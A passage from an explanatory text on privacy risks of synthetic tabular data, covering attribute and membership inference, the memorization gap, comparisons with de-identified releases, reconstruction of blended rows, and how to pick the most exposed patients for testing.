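The result was reversed on the diabetes survey. The random forest scored 33.6 when the ten known attributes included age, income, general health and blood pressure, and 29.6 when they mostly described habits and access to health care. Golob and colleagues conclude that how revealing an attribute is depends on the data.

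The hospital could therefore miss a serious risk if it tests only with age, sex and district as the known attributes. An insurer, for example, might know Marta's medication from past claims, and that could reveal her HIV status much more reliably than her age and address. The hospital can repeat the test for each plausible attacker without generating new synthetic data, because only the attacker's inputs change.

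## Telling a leak about one person from a fact about the population

Suppose the hospital trains another generator on 1,000 people who came for a general health check. In the release, 60% of smokers over 60 have chronic lung disease, against 10% of non-smokers. An insurer knows that Jonas is 64 and smokes. It trains a classifier on the release, and the classifier predicts that he has lung disease.

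This guess has about a 60% chance of being right whether or not Jonas came for the check. Suppose the real table has 200 smokers over 60, including Jonas, and 120 of them are ill. Without his record, the share who are ill would be 59.8% if he is ill (119 of 199) and 60.3% if he is well (120 of 199), so his record has almost no effect on what the insurer concludes about him.

Marta's colleague could correctly infer her HIV status either from a pattern of this kind or because the generator copied her row. An attack's accuracy on members is the same in both cases, so a high score alone doesn't show that anyone's record leaked.

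### Inference as imputation

Statisticians routinely fill in missing values from known ones, a task called imputation. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether attribute inference attacks do anything more. They studied attacks on classifiers trained on private records rather than attacks on synthetic data, but the same question arises for both.

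Jayaraman and Evans trained one of their classifiers on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which operation a patient had. The attacker knew the rest of a patient's record and wanted to find out whether the patient was Hispanic. In one typical attack, the attacker ran the record through the classifier with each possible answer and kept the answer that gave higher confidence in the patient's actual operation. For comparison, Jayaraman and Evans trained an imputation model on other records from the same population and gave it no access to the classifier.

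Calling every patient non-Hispanic was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three of the attacks did worse, at 58% to 64%. The best attack reached 74%, but it used the imputation model's estimate as one of its inputs.

Access to the classifier helped much more when the attacker had little other data. In a second test, the attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of them were. About 28% of all patients in the hospital data are Hispanic.

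| Records the attacker already has | Imputation alone | Attack that queries the classifier | Attack that also uses its internal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 50 records, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, while the white-box attack was right half the time. Jayaraman and Evans attribute this gain to what the classifier reveals about the population, not to memorized details of particular patients. Marta's colleague is in a similar position, because someone with no hospital records of their own can learn a lot from a release even if it contains no memorized information about any patient.

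We can therefore split what an attacker gains from a release into two parts:

gain = (accuracy on non-members − accuracy without the release) + (accuracy on members − accuracy on non-members)

The first bracket measures what an attacker can learn about the population from the release. The second is the memorization gap, the extra accuracy the attack gains when the target's record was in the training data.

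Studies that subtract "a baseline" may mean either of these comparisons. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, subtract the best guess that the attacker could make without the release. Their attacker already has every record except the target's and can learn the population's patterns from those, so whatever remains after the subtraction comes from the target's own record. For an attacker who starts with less, the remainder would mix what the release reveals about the population with what it leaks about the target.

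### The memorization gap

The hospital can measure the gap with a random holdout group, as Amin and colleagues did for synthetic text. It runs the same attribute inference attack on the training group and the holdout group, then subtracts the attack's accuracy on the holdout group from its accuracy on the training group.

Without a random split, the attack might do worse on the holdout patients simply because they differ from the people in the release, for example by coming from a different year or clinic. Annamalai and colleagues needed no holdout group because they had randomized the target's secret, but a hospital can't do this to data it wants to publish.

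Golob and colleagues measured the gap on 1,000 rows of the Adult census data. The attacker knew everything about each person except whether their income was high or low. The table gives average scores for three attacks: a random forest, a neural network and a method that copies from the most similar synthetic rows. Guessing scores 50. ARF is a generator built from decision trees.

| Generator | Members | Non-members | Memorization gap |
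|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | 2.3 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| MST (ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| PrivateGSD (ε = 1) | 56.5 | 54.4 | 2.1 |

With synthetic data from either TabDDPM or Synthpop, an attacker does about 22 points better than guessing on people outside the training data. TabDDPM adds another 13.5 points for the people it was trained on, about eight times as much as Synthpop does. That 13.5-point gap is close to the gap for one of the de-identified releases, although every TabDDPM row is synthetic.

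TabDDPM was the only synthetic data generator whose gap was clearly above zero. Golob and colleagues tested six generators with differential privacy, whose gaps ranged from −0.1 to 2.1, all small enough to be due to chance. CTGAN's small gap is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks learned almost nothing about income from its output.

If a hospital runs this test once, with 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and an accuracy of around 73%, the gap will typically vary by about two points in either direction by chance, so the hospital could not tell Synthpop's 1.6-point gap from zero. The gap is also an average over all members, so it can hide a leak about a few of them. If a generator copied 10 of 1,000 patients exactly and learned only general patterns from the rest, the attack's accuracy on members would rise by less than 0.3 points, too little for the test to detect.

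The most accurate attack may be the worst at finding memorization. Golob and colleagues inferred people's sex from releases based on 10,000 rows of Adult. Averaged over all the releases, the neural network scored 80.6 on members with a gap of 1.3, while the method that copies from similar rows scored 75.2 with a gap of 4.0. This is probably because a neural network smooths over individual rows to find general patterns, while the copying method repeats whatever the nearest rows contain.

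### A guess that would fit any table

The gap depends on which attacks the hospital tries. In *Data Reconstruction* (2024), Edith Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues sought a definition that covers every possible attacker and found that the obvious one fails.

Suppose an attacker reads the release and then describes a patient in full. The attempt succeeds if somebody in the real table fits the description. Some descriptions will succeed without any leak, because nearly every table of 1,000 cancer patients includes an HIV-negative woman in her sixties with breast cancer. Comparing the attacker's success rate with that of the best fixed guess, made without the release, would not reveal a leak, because that guess is already right nearly 100% of the time. Even an attacker who recovered Marta's entire row could not do noticeably better.

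In their example, half the images in a dataset are copies of the Mona Lisa and the rest are photos of private citizens. Guessing "the Mona Lisa" is then always correct, which sets the baseline so high that recovering a citizen's photo would not count as an attack.

They solve this by making each attacker its own baseline. They take the guess that the attacker made from the release and check it against two tables: the real one, and a fresh one drawn from the same population that the generator never saw. The generator is secure if, for every attacker,

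P(guess fits the real table) ≤ e^ε × P(same guess fits a fresh table) + δ

where ε and δ are small allowances. Cohen and colleagues call this property Narcissus resiliency, after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection, because the attacker competes against itself.

Suppose an attacker always names the rarest combination of values in the release. If the generator copies rare rows, as the Bayesian network copied Marta's, the guess fits the real table every time. If the same combination would appear in only one fresh table in 50, the inequality with δ = 0 requires e^ε ≥ 50, so the generator fails for any ε below about 3.9. An attacker who names the woman with breast cancer succeeds equally often on real and fresh tables, which is allowed even when ε is 0.

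Edith Cohen and colleagues prove that resistance to membership inference and differential privacy are both special cases of this property. Golob and colleagues' memorization gap approximates the property in practice by replacing the fresh table with a group of non-members and "every attacker" with a few actual attacks. A gap near zero is therefore consistent with the property but can't establish it.

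### Is an accurate guess about a non-member a privacy breach?

Researchers disagree about whether the insurer's guess about Jonas is a privacy problem. In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes how this standard fails under formal analysis. The hospital's release would violate the standard by showing that smokers get lung disease, because the insurer would learn something new about Jonas even if he had never visited the hospital.

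Many privacy researchers concluded that the standard was wrong. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) discusses a 1954 study that linked smoking to deaths from lung cancer. A smoker born in the 1980s may pay higher insurance premiums because of that link. The paper accepts that this is harmful but does not count it as a disclosure, because the study can't have used the data of someone not yet born. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) counts an unwanted inference as a breach only if including the person's record caused it.

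The question came up in a public argument over the US census. Kenny and others used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the Census Bureau's new differentially private data as with the older data, and Kenny's team took this as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the method had worked as intended, because it is supposed to preserve patterns that hold across a population. They wrote that counting the smoker's case as a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack."

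The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues also concluded that only members can suffer attribute disclosure, and that a hospital should compare the accuracy on members with a non-member baseline. Since models are nearly always slightly more accurate on their training data, the hospital also has to decide how large a gap it will accept.

The panel added a second condition. A large gap is unacceptable only if the accuracy on members is also high in absolute terms. If an attack has an AUC of 0.9 on members and 0.6 on non-members, the attacker learns members' diagnoses with high accuracy, and the hospital should worry. The panel contrasts this with AUCs of 0.4 and 0.1, where the difference is the same but even the attack on members does worse than chance. (The contrast is not ideal, since an attacker who reversed every guess would turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9.)

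Others count the inference itself as the harm. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) argues that under Canada's Privacy Act, publishing answers that reveal a person's disease with high accuracy breaches her privacy, even if the inference comes from other people's records. Cormode's *Personal privacy vs population privacy* (2011) showed that an attacker can accurately infer private attributes with a classifier trained on differentially private data. Jayaraman and Evans cite his view that this is a privacy risk whether or not the person was in the training data. They add that researchers can dismiss such inferences as "science" only when the attacker already knows the population's patterns.

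Under either view, the insurer's guess about Jonas is 60% accurate, the memorization gap is close to zero, and he may pay more for his insurance. On the panel's view, the hospital has disclosed nothing about him, and the way to protect him is to regulate what insurers may do with such predictions. On the other view, the hospital's release has harmed him, and he could not have prevented the harm by refusing to take part.

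The first position is harder to accept when the guess is nearly certain. Suppose a release shows that 99 of the 100 people in Alice's postcode smoke. If Alice is one of the smokers, removing her leaves 98 of 99, which is still about 99%. The gap is negligible, so this does not count as disclosure under the panel's rule, yet anyone who knows Alice's postcode can be almost sure that she smokes.

It still seems right to judge a generator by the gap, because no generator can both preserve a pattern and hide it. But the hospital also chooses which patterns to publish. If researchers need only tumour types and survival times, it can leave HIV status out of the table, and then nobody can infer it from the release. The gap doesn't help with this decision, which depends on how accurately an attacker could infer HIV status for anyone, member or not, and whether the research justifies that risk.

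Supporters of the first position accept that such decisions exist but classify them differently. Pilgram and colleagues write that harm to non-members calls for a broader ethical framework than a disclosure measure can provide. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) treats harmful uses of accurate statistics as a policy matter, and an agency might stop publishing a dataset because of them even though no confidential record had leaked. The practical danger is that a hospital measures only the gap, finds it small, and never makes the policy decision.

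### Turning attribute inference into membership inference

Any memorization gap also gives the attacker a way to infer membership. Suppose the insurer already knows a person's income and wants to know whether that person was in the training data. It runs the attribute inference attack as if the income were unknown and guesses "member" whenever the attack gets the income right. The true positive rate is the attribute inference attack's accuracy on members, and the false positive rate is its accuracy on non-members. The membership advantage is the difference between these rates, so it equals the memorization gap.

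With TabDDPM's scores, and equal numbers of high and low earners, this gives an advantage of 0.135. The attack is weak because it also infers most non-members' incomes correctly, so if half the candidates are members, a "member" guess is right only 54% of the time. But it shows why a generator that resists every membership attack can't have a large memorization gap. Such a generator can still allow accurate inferences about everyone, as in Jonas's case.

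Golob and colleagues built a stronger version that uses all the hidden attributes. They run the attack on a candidate's quasi-identifiers, compare the guesses with the candidate's true values, and use the overall score as evidence of membership. They compared this version with two standard attacks based on the distance to the nearest synthetic row.

The two approaches ranked the releases almost identically. Both showed that the de-identified releases and TabDDPM were exposed, but did little better than guessing against MST. The distance attacks were stronger, with AUCs as high as 1.00 across three datasets, while the attribute-based score never exceeded 0.77.

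The two methods agreed much less about individuals. Golob and colleagues used each method to rank 10,000 members of TabDDPM's training data by exposure. One method placed 3,269 of them in the more exposed half while the other placed them in the less exposed half, or vice versa. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on roughly 5,000 people, so the methods share some information but far from all of it (their rank correlation was 0.41).

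The people flagged only by the distance attack mostly had ordinary quasi-identifiers but rare hidden values, and the release contained a near-exact copy of their record. Only 2% of them were among the tenth of the population with the most unusual quasi-identifiers, compared with 19% of those flagged only by the attribute-based score. This second group included more women and members of racial minorities. People in this group had common hidden values, and the release contained no exact copy of their records.

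Some of this disagreement may have nothing to do with memorization, since common values are easy to guess for anyone. But the attribute-based score did help predict membership, with an AUC of 0.71 for people with the most unusual quasi-identifiers and 0.63 for everyone else. A hospital that ran only the distance attack could therefore overlook patients whose records influenced the release without appearing in it.

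## How the risk differs from releasing raw or de-identified records

A synthetic table that exposes a few patients may still be the hospital's safest option, because the alternatives leak too. The hospital could instead publish the raw table, or it could publish de-identified data, made by removing names and record numbers and then suppressing, coarsening or swapping some of the remaining values.

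### Looking up a row or inferring from many

If the raw table is released, an insurer that holds Marta's complete record can search for it and learn with certainty whether she is in the table, so the attack has an advantage of 1. Marta's colleague, who knows only her age, sex, district and tumour, can find the one row that matches and read her HIV status and every other column.

De-identification makes the search harder, but the rows still belong to real people. A common standard, k-anonymity, requires each combination of quasi-identifiers in the table to appear in at least k rows. With k = 10, the colleague finds ten or more rows that could be Marta's. If all of them are marked HIV positive, the colleague learns her status without knowing which row is hers. The standard covers only the columns that the hospital counted as quasi-identifiers. If the hospital left the treatment cost column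 unchanged, an insurer that knows the exact cost of Marta's treatment can use it to find her row and read the rest.

A synthetic table is designed to contain no real person's row, so an attacker can't find Marta's record by searching for it. The attacker has to infer her membership from small changes in the release, and can be wrong. If half the candidates are patients, the earlier attack that looks for two rows with a rare combination is wrong about 31 of every 100 people it flags, and the insurer might still refuse those 31. The uncertainty also protects real patients somewhat, because they can plausibly deny that they were in the data.

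### Privacy gain

Stadler and colleagues proposed a way to put the three kinds of release on one scale:

privacy gain = advantage on the raw data − advantage on the release

A gain of 0 means the release protects the patient no better than publishing the raw table would. For membership inference, the attacker's advantage on raw data is always 1, so the gain is 1 minus the advantage on the release. Marta's cardiac sarcoma gave the attacker an advantage of 0.63 when the hospital used separate column counts, so her gain is 0.37.

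For attribute inference, the advantage is the memorization gap for a single person, and it can be small even on raw data. Suppose a patient is HIV negative, and an attacker would guess this correctly 99% of the time without her record. Looking her up in the raw table raises that to 100%, an advantage of only 0.01. Releasing synthetic data instead can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage by at most 0.01, even if the release is perfectly safe. So a low privacy gain means either that the release protects her badly or that her raw record would have revealed little the attacker couldn't already guess. To tell which, the hospital has to look separately at the advantage from the raw data and the advantage from the synthetic data.

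### Five typical people and five outliers

Stadler and colleagues used this measure in the first large comparison. They drew tables of 1,000 records from Texas hospital data and from the Adult census data, then made synthetic tables of the same size using separate counts for each column, a Bayesian network or CTGAN. They used shadow models to attack ten people per dataset. Five were chosen at random, and five were outliers with a rare category or an extreme number, such as very high hospital charges.

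The random targets had a privacy gain close to 1, but many of the outliers did not. When the attacker used summary statistics, four of the five hospital outliers had an average gain below 0.8 across the three generators. One of them had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, so the synthetic data protected this person little or no better than the real data would have.

Who was most exposed also depended on the generator and the attack. Three of the hospital outliers had privacy gains below 0.3 with CTGAN but up to 0.77 with separate counts. On the census data, every target had a gain of at least 0.64 with separate counts when the attacker used summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations between columns instead, the lowest gain fell below 0.32 and belonged to a different person. This is surprising, because the separate-counts generator draws each column independently.

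Stadler and colleagues then de-identified the hospital data using a procedure that NHS England had described. It groups categories, coarsens dates and places, deletes rows with rare values, caps extreme numbers and enforces k-anonymity on the demographic columns, here with k = 10. The procedure strongly protected only two of the five outliers, whose rows it was likely to delete. Their privacy gain was at least 0.8 against every attack, while the other three had a gain of 0.3 or less against at least one.

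The Bayesian network raised those three to at least 0.48 against the summary-statistics attack. One patient did worse with the Bayesian network than with de-identification, gaining 0.62 instead of 1.0 against the correlations attack. On these figures, the synthetic data protected the worst-off patients better than de-identification did.

The results for attribute inference depended on which attribute was secret. When it was a patient's length of stay, the Bayesian network gave all five outliers nearly perfect privacy gains, while de-identification gave three of them gains of 0.2 or less. When it was race, neither method improved privacy much. Stadler and colleagues broke down the figures for one patient, whose gain was small because the attacker had little advantage even with the raw data.

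They judged synthetic data unfavourably mostly because it reduced accuracy. They trained a classifier on each kind of table to predict a patient's risk of dying on a five-level scale, then tested it on real patients from the following year.

| Training data | Accuracy, 1,000 records | Accuracy, 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Bayesian network | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Bayesian network with differential privacy (ε = 10) | 62.0% | 68.4% |

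The de-identified table gave 70.5% with 1,000 records, close to the result for the raw data. Simple averages lost far more accuracy than predictions did. The average accommodation charge was between 9,000 and 11,000 in the raw tables but between 218,000 and 232,000 in the Bayesian network's output.

Most of that error came from taking each column's range from other patients' records. Stadler and colleagues did this because a generator needs the lowest and highest value of each column, and the highest real bill can expose a patient. With the real ranges, the error in the average charge fell from 215,000 to 9,000, but three of the five outliers then had a privacy gain of at most 0.35.

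### The 2024 rebuttal

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, examined the code behind these results and objected to how it ran the membership game. The tables with the target contained an outlier, but the test tables without the target contained none. An attacker could therefore win by noticing that an outlier was present, without recognizing the target.

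The size of this effect depends on how rare the outliers are. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a bill of over a million, the target is such a patient, and the synthetic data always shows whether the original table contains such a bill. If the tables without the target never include another such patient, an attacker who looks for a huge bill has an advantage of 1. If the challenger fills each of those tables with 1,000 random people, 63% of the tables contain such a bill anyway, as with the cardiac sarcoma. The false positive rate then rises from 0 to 63%, the advantage drops to 0.37, and the target's privacy gain rises from 0 to 0.63.

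Sarmin and colleagues found that the attacker's success dropped significantly once they included other outliers. They also pointed out that a single setting, k = 10, is not enough to judge de-identification. In their own comparison on the Texas data, which covered a range of settings, synthetic data balanced privacy and accuracy better than the same de-identification procedure.

The objection is a good one, and it undermines the most striking number, the gain of less than 0.005 for one patient. In a realistic test, other patients with extreme values would probably have made that patient harder to single out. The de-identified releases were tested in the same game, so their low gains are doubtful too.

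Protection is still uneven despite this objection, which applies to attacks that detect something unusual in general. Attacks based on counting queries instead check for the target's own combination of values, which other outliers rarely share, and they have also worked well against very unusual people. Sarmin and colleagues' membership game also draws its target at random, so a good average result is little evidence of how well outliers are protected.

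The broader claim that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than de-identification is much weaker. It is based on one value of k and a few patients, and Sarmin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same hospital data.

### De-identified and synthetic tables under the same attacks

A more recent benchmark by Golob and colleagues covers many more targets and runs the same attacks on de-identified and synthetic tables. On Adult, the random forest attack scored 52.3 against a release that used cell suppression, 38.9 against TabDDPM, and 16.0 against MST at ε = 0.1.

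The release with cell suppression was more exposed to the attack than any of the synthetic ones. Cell suppression blanks out the riskiest values but leaves the rest of each real row in place, so the attack can recover much of what remains.

The other de-identification method in the study, rank swapping, exchanges values between rows but leaves most columns untouched. Golob and colleagues copied the hidden columns from the release, row by row, without using anything they knew about the targets, and scored 49.3. The attack works only if the release keeps the rows in their original order. A hospital could prevent this by shuffling the rows, but each row would still consist mostly of one real person's values.

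De-identified data also leaks more about members in particular. In the test with a hidden income column, the memorization gap was about 20 points for cell suppression, 13.5 for TabDDPM, and almost nothing for MST. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, was therefore closer to cell suppression than to MST. For a hospital deciding whether to publish synthetic or de-identified data, the choice of generator matters at least as much.

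The comparison probably makes de-identification look safer than it is, because Golob and colleagues left out attacks that work only on real rows, such as picking out one person's row or finding a group of matching rows that all share the same secret.

The methods also expose different people. Golob and colleagues found that the people most at risk were the majority under cell suppression and those with rare characteristics under TabDDPM. This fits the earlier hospital results, in which de-identification protected the outliers whose rows it deleted. Marta might therefore be safer with a de-identified table without her row than with a diffusion model's synthetic data, while the woman in her sixties with breast cancer might be safer with the synthetic data. But deleting Marta's row also removes the hospital's only case of cardiac sarcoma from the research.

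### How the size of the table changes the comparison

In tests by Golob and colleagues, more data made cell suppression riskier and TabDDPM safer. Cell suppression probably became riskier because of the rule that decides which values to hide. Suppose a hospital hides values until at least ten patients share every visible combination. If 3 in 1,000 patients have a certain combination, a table of 1,000 patients contains three of them, and the hospital has to hide at least one of the values. A table of 100,000 contains 300, so the hospital can publish the combination in full. Each row then shows more of a real person's values, which gives an attacker more information.

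The second effect probably has the same cause as in the tests on bank data, where the diffusion model was trained on each record less often when the table was larger. The case for synthetic data over cell suppression is therefore stronger for large tables.

Very small tables are hard to protect by either method. *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) describes a generator for blood-clotting measurements taken from 23 patients over the course of pregnancy. In each of 40 random splits, the researchers built the generator from 15 patients' profiles and held out the other 8. The median distance to the nearest synthetic profile was 10.7 for the patients used and 15.4 for those held out, so distance gave some indication of who was a member. One setting moved the synthetic profiles further from the real ones but also distorted the relationships between measurements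 from different visits.

De-identification would hardly be an option for these patients. With k = 10, a table of 23 people can contain at most two different combinations of quasi-identifiers.

### Rows blended from a few real neighbours

Some methods produce artificial rows by picking a real record as a seed, finding similar real records, and blending a few of them. They don't learn a model of the whole table. *Neighborhood Watch*, by Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, tests three of these methods, all of which have uses in healthcare.

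SMOTE picks one of the seed's nearest neighbours and places the new row at a random point on the line between the two:

new row = seed + λ × (neighbour − seed), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Avatar compresses the records into a few coordinates, takes a randomly weighted average of the k nearest neighbours, and converts the result back into a row. Simulant fills each column with the value of a randomly chosen neighbour and adds a little noise, taking strongly correlated columns from the same neighbour.

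Avatar's developers promised "no risk of reidentification", and several hospitals, universities and government agencies use a commercial product based on Avatar. Two studies of multiple sclerosis released Avatar data with k = 2, which means each artificial patient is a blend of just two real ones, much as with SMOTE.

An attacker can sometimes undo the blending with geometry. Suppose a release contains these six invented rows:

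| Synthetic row | Age | Tumour size (mm) | Blood marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 22 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 39 | 30 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 42 | 36 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 35 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 36 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 37 | 50 | 2.0 |

Rows 1 to 3 lie on a straight line, since each year of age adds 2 mm and raises the marker by 0.4. Rows 4 to 6 lie on another, where each year adds 10 mm and lowers the marker by 1.0. The lines cross at age 34, 20 mm and a marker value of 5.0. With three or more numerical columns, two lines almost never cross by chance, so the crossing point is very probably a real patient who was an endpoint of both.

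Ganev and others built an attack called ReconSMOTE on this idea. On eight datasets, every record it reconstructed was real, and it recovered an average of 85% of the real records it targeted. The attack was easier because SMOTE had used each real record many times, as people do when they want extra examples of a rare class. Lautraite and colleagues extended the attack to releases that use each real record as a seed only once. Their version also works against Avatar with k = 2 and reconstructed a significant part of a breast tumour dataset.

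They also traced synthetic rows back to their seeds by working out which rows each real record was likely to produce. This requires the entire real table, so it is a test for the hospital to run rather than a realistic attack. But it shows that these methods preserve a link between rows and people, because each row starts from a particular person's record. The main protection of synthetic data is that it has no such link, so a hospital should probably treat the output of these methods as de-identified data, whatever the vendor calls it.

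### Synthetic genomes and the CanPath test

*PRISM-G*, a paper on scoring the privacy of synthetic genomes, points out that a genome can identify a person even after the hospital removes the name. Removing identifiers therefore protects patients much less in a table of genomes than in a table of bills, which makes synthetic genomes an attractive alternative.

Synthetic records carry their own risks. *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (2021) tested several generators with membership attacks, and none performed consistently well. For one of them, a restricted Boltzmann machine (an early kind of neural network), larger training sets protected the targets better.

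Some statistical generators shuffle haplotypes, stretches of DNA that people inherit as a block. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, which is promoting its own generator, warns that this can expose segments with sensitive information about a participant. A synthetic genome made this way might not match any real person's whole genome but still contain someone's rare variant, so a test that compares only whole genomes could miss the leak.

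In autumn 2026, CanPath, a Canadian health study that follows people across ten provinces, publicized a test of synthetic genomes on its own cohort. Reem Al-Saidi led the study, a collaboration between CanPath and the University of Windsor. Schaessens Coleman (2026), in *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private*, identifies the generator as HAPNEST. *HAPNEST efficient large scale generation and evaluation of synthetic datasets* describes it as an efficient way to produce genomes and traits for artificial people. Marra (2026), in *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?*, sums up the study's lesson as "privacy has to be proven, not assumed". The test covers only one generator and one cohort, so other holders of genetic data have a reason to test their own releases but can't use this result to estimate how much those releases leak.

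### What the hospital can predict before it publishes

De-identification follows fixed rules, so the hospital can see exactly which rows and values will remain and count how many patients are still unique in any set of columns it thinks to check. But it can't know what data outsiders already have, such as an insurer's file of exact bills.

With a generator, the hospital can't be sure what information will remain either. Stadler and colleagues argue that to predict a patient's privacy gain, the hospital would need to know which features of the release an attacker will use and whether the generator preserves them. With a neural generator, it knows neither in advance. Even a generator that used only separate counts for each column left some people exposed to an attack on correlations.

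Sarmin and colleagues dispute that synthetic data is unusually unpredictable. In their tests, accuracy generally changed predictably with the settings, and so did privacy for two generators designed for differential privacy. The attacker's advantage was more erratic for other generators, and most erratic for k-anonymity. The two groups were partly asking different questions, since a hospital may be able to predict that a stricter setting will lower the overall risk without knowing whether Marta remains exposed.

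Differential privacy lets the hospital calculate a limit on Marta's membership risk before it releases the data. With ε = 0.1, no membership attack can have an advantage above e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.11, so her privacy gain is at least 0.89. The limit holds only if the software is correct, and Stadler and colleagues found faults in two implementations.

For any other generator, the hospital has to generate the synthetic data and then attack it before publishing it. The hospital is well placed to do this because it holds the real table and can pick the patients it is most worried about. If the attack shows that Marta is exposed, the hospital can still drop a column, merge more categories or choose another generator. After publication, it can't recall downloaded copies, and attackers can try any method that researchers develop later.

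## How averages and similarity tests miss the people most at risk

A hospital that attacks its own synthetic data before publishing will usually sum up the results in one number. Suppose it could test all 1,000 patients, and the attack had an advantage of 0.9 against ten of them and 0 against everyone else. The mean advantage would be

(10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 0.009

In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, chance typically moves the measured advantage by about 0.02, so the hospital could not tell this result from guessing. It would publish the data, and an attacker could identify the ten almost every time.

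### Why a few people carry most of the risk

A record changes the generator's output most when few other records resemble it. In the earlier example, counting rows with Marta's rare combination of values gave the attacker an advantage of 0.33, while counting rows from her district gave only 0.03. Neural generators don't keep such counts, but the same problem arises because they can learn about cardiac sarcomas only from Marta's row. Meeus and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman which suggests that a model may have to memorize rare examples to be accurate on data with many rare kinds of case.

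In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how unevenly the risk falls. They studied image classifiers, which train quickly enough for them to measure the risk to every record. They trained 200,000, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photos, and recorded how often an attack correctly judged whether each photo was in the training data. At a threshold that flagged 0.01% of non-members, the attack found 1.5% of members. When they left the 5,000 most exposed photos out of the calculation, it found only 0.1% of the remaining members. A tenth of the photos accounted for more than nine-tenths of the members found. Most of these photos were atypical, and some had the wrong label.

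### What a low false positive rate reveals

The choice of measure decides whether such a group is visible. Suppose an attack gives nine of the hospital's 1,000 patients higher scores than any non-member, and scores the other 991 no differently from non-members. The AUC is 0.5045, which looks harmless. The true positive rate depends on how many false positives the hospital allows:

| False positive rate | True positive rate if guessing | True positive rate of this attack |
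|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, lucky guesses about the other 991 patients far outnumber the nine. At 0.1%, there are few lucky guesses, and the attack finds ten times as many members as guessing would. Guépin and colleagues report that researchers adopted this measure as evidence grew that some records are much more exposed than others. The MIDST organisers scored attacks at 10%, which is probably too high to reveal a group this small.

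The measure needs many non-members. With 1,000 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to one person, so a single unusual non-member can change the result. The measure also works only if scores are comparable between people, and distance scores are not, because they are biased towards typical patients. Even when it shows that somebody is exposed, it does not identify that person.

### Choosing whom to attack

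The shadow-model attack does give a separate result for each person, but it takes hours per person, so the hospital has to choose whom to test. Earlier studies picked people at random, picked people with a rare value in one column, or picked those whose values had the lowest combined probability. Meeus and colleagues proposed a vulnerability score, which is a record's mean distance to its nearest neighbours in the real table:

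vulnerability = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) ÷ k

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest other record, d₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on. They used k = 5. The distance is 1 minus a similarity score that weights categorical and numerical columns by the number of each. If all columns are categorical, the distance is the share of columns in which two records differ.

The hospital's table has five columns. Suppose the patient most like Marta differs from her in one column and the next four differ in two. Marta's score is then (0.2 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.36. A woman in her sixties with breast cancer has more than five exact matches in the table, so her score is 0. The hospital can compute this score for all 1,000 patients in seconds, without training a generator.

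Meeus and colleagues used each method to choose ten targets and ran the same shadow-model attack on them. The table gives the mean AUCs.

| How they chose the targets | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, Bayesian network | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest combined probability | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
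| Vulnerability score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The score beat the best of the other methods by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and random choice by about 21. The difference was largest for the Bayesian network on UK census data. There, the ten most isolated people had an average AUC of 0.86, but anyone who tested ten random people would conclude that the attack barely works. Using anywhere from 1 to 50 neighbours hardly changed the results. The score also picked out more exposed people for a second, very different attack, with an average gain of 5.2 points.

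The older methods do worse because they ignore how columns combine. The first looks at one column at a time, and the second multiplies the frequencies of a person's values as if the columns were independent. The vulnerability score compares whole records, but it can also underestimate a person's risk. Suppose the hospital has one male patient with breast cancer, who differs from many of the women with it only in sex. His score is 0.2, well below Marta's. But if the generator counts combinations of sex and tumour, a man with breast cancer will appear in 63% of 1,000-row releases when he is a member and in none when he isn't. He is as exposed as Marta was when hers was the only cardiac sarcoma.

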